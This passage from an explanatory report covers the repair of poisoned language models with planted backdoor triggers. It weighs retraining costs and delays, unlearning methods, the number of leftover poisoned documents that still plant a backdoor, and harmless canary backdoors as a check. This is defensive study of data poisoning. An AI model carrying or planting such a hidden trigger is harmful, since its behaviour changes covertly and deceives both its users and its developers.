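Many companies can afford about $100,000. But suppose a much larger model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 25,000 times as many. Retraining it on the same chips would take about 1.3 billion chip-hours and cost $2.5 billion. Each $1 increase in the hourly price would add about $1.3 billion.

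The delay could matter as much as the cost. With 100,000 A100s, the larger run would take about 530 days. Chips three times as fast would cut that to about six months, and would also lower the bill if they cost less than three times as much per hour. The 13-billion-parameter model would take only about four days on 512 A100s.

Retraining would produce a new base model, so the developer would have to repeat post-training and safety tests. If post-training took a tenth as much computation as pretraining, it would add about $250 million for the larger model. Before retraining, the developer would also have to find the poison, which can be slow in a large corpus. In the meantime, the developer might have to keep the old model in use or withdraw it.

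Developers who knew the trigger could avoid nearly all of this cost. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the larger model would have about 2 trillion parameters. Training it on another 84 million tokens to ignore one trigger would cost about $5,000. It is uncertain whether so little text would be enough, since the largest models in Bouger and colleagues' study had 8 billion parameters.

Retraining also fails if enough of the poison stays in the corpus. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that the new model learns the same trigger from the remaining examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers had altered 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the altered examples before retraining was not enough to remove the defect. An unlearning method called selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poison, removed one type of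 backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the altered examples.

Those experiments used image classifiers, and partial removal may work better for language models. If a corpus contains 500 planted documents and the developer removes 80%, 100 remain, which was too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models. With 1,000 planted documents, 200 would remain, a number the team didn't test.

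Skew is harder to fix by retraining because there may be no obvious set of documents to delete. A developer who removes state media from a Uyghur corpus will have less Uyghur text, and what remains may have its own slant. The developer has to decide what a fair corpus would contain and then find or write the missing text.

### Is a poisoned model beyond repair?

A poisoned model can be repaired. Retraining without the planted text removes its influence completely, and Bouger and colleagues suppressed known triggers with only 20 batches of training. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor without showing the model its trigger, because they knew what behavior the backdoor caused.

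The claim is partly true when the developer knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. A repair may still work then, but it is hard to confirm because the developer can't measure how often an unknown trigger succeeds.

Standard tests of unlearning can be falsely reassuring. They typically check whether the model still predicts the deleted examples suspiciously well, as it would if it had trained on them. Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on this check. For a more sensitive test, the team had added random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning with most of the methods, the model's responses to small changes in those examples still correlated with the noise.

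Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar check for pretraining, in which developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors as canaries at several poison rates and test which ones remain at the end. A repair that fails to remove a known backdoor probably can't be trusted to remove an unknown one. The canaries should cover several kinds of behaviour, because a developer who planted only language-switching triggers might see them all disappear while an attacker's fixed-sentence backdoor remained.
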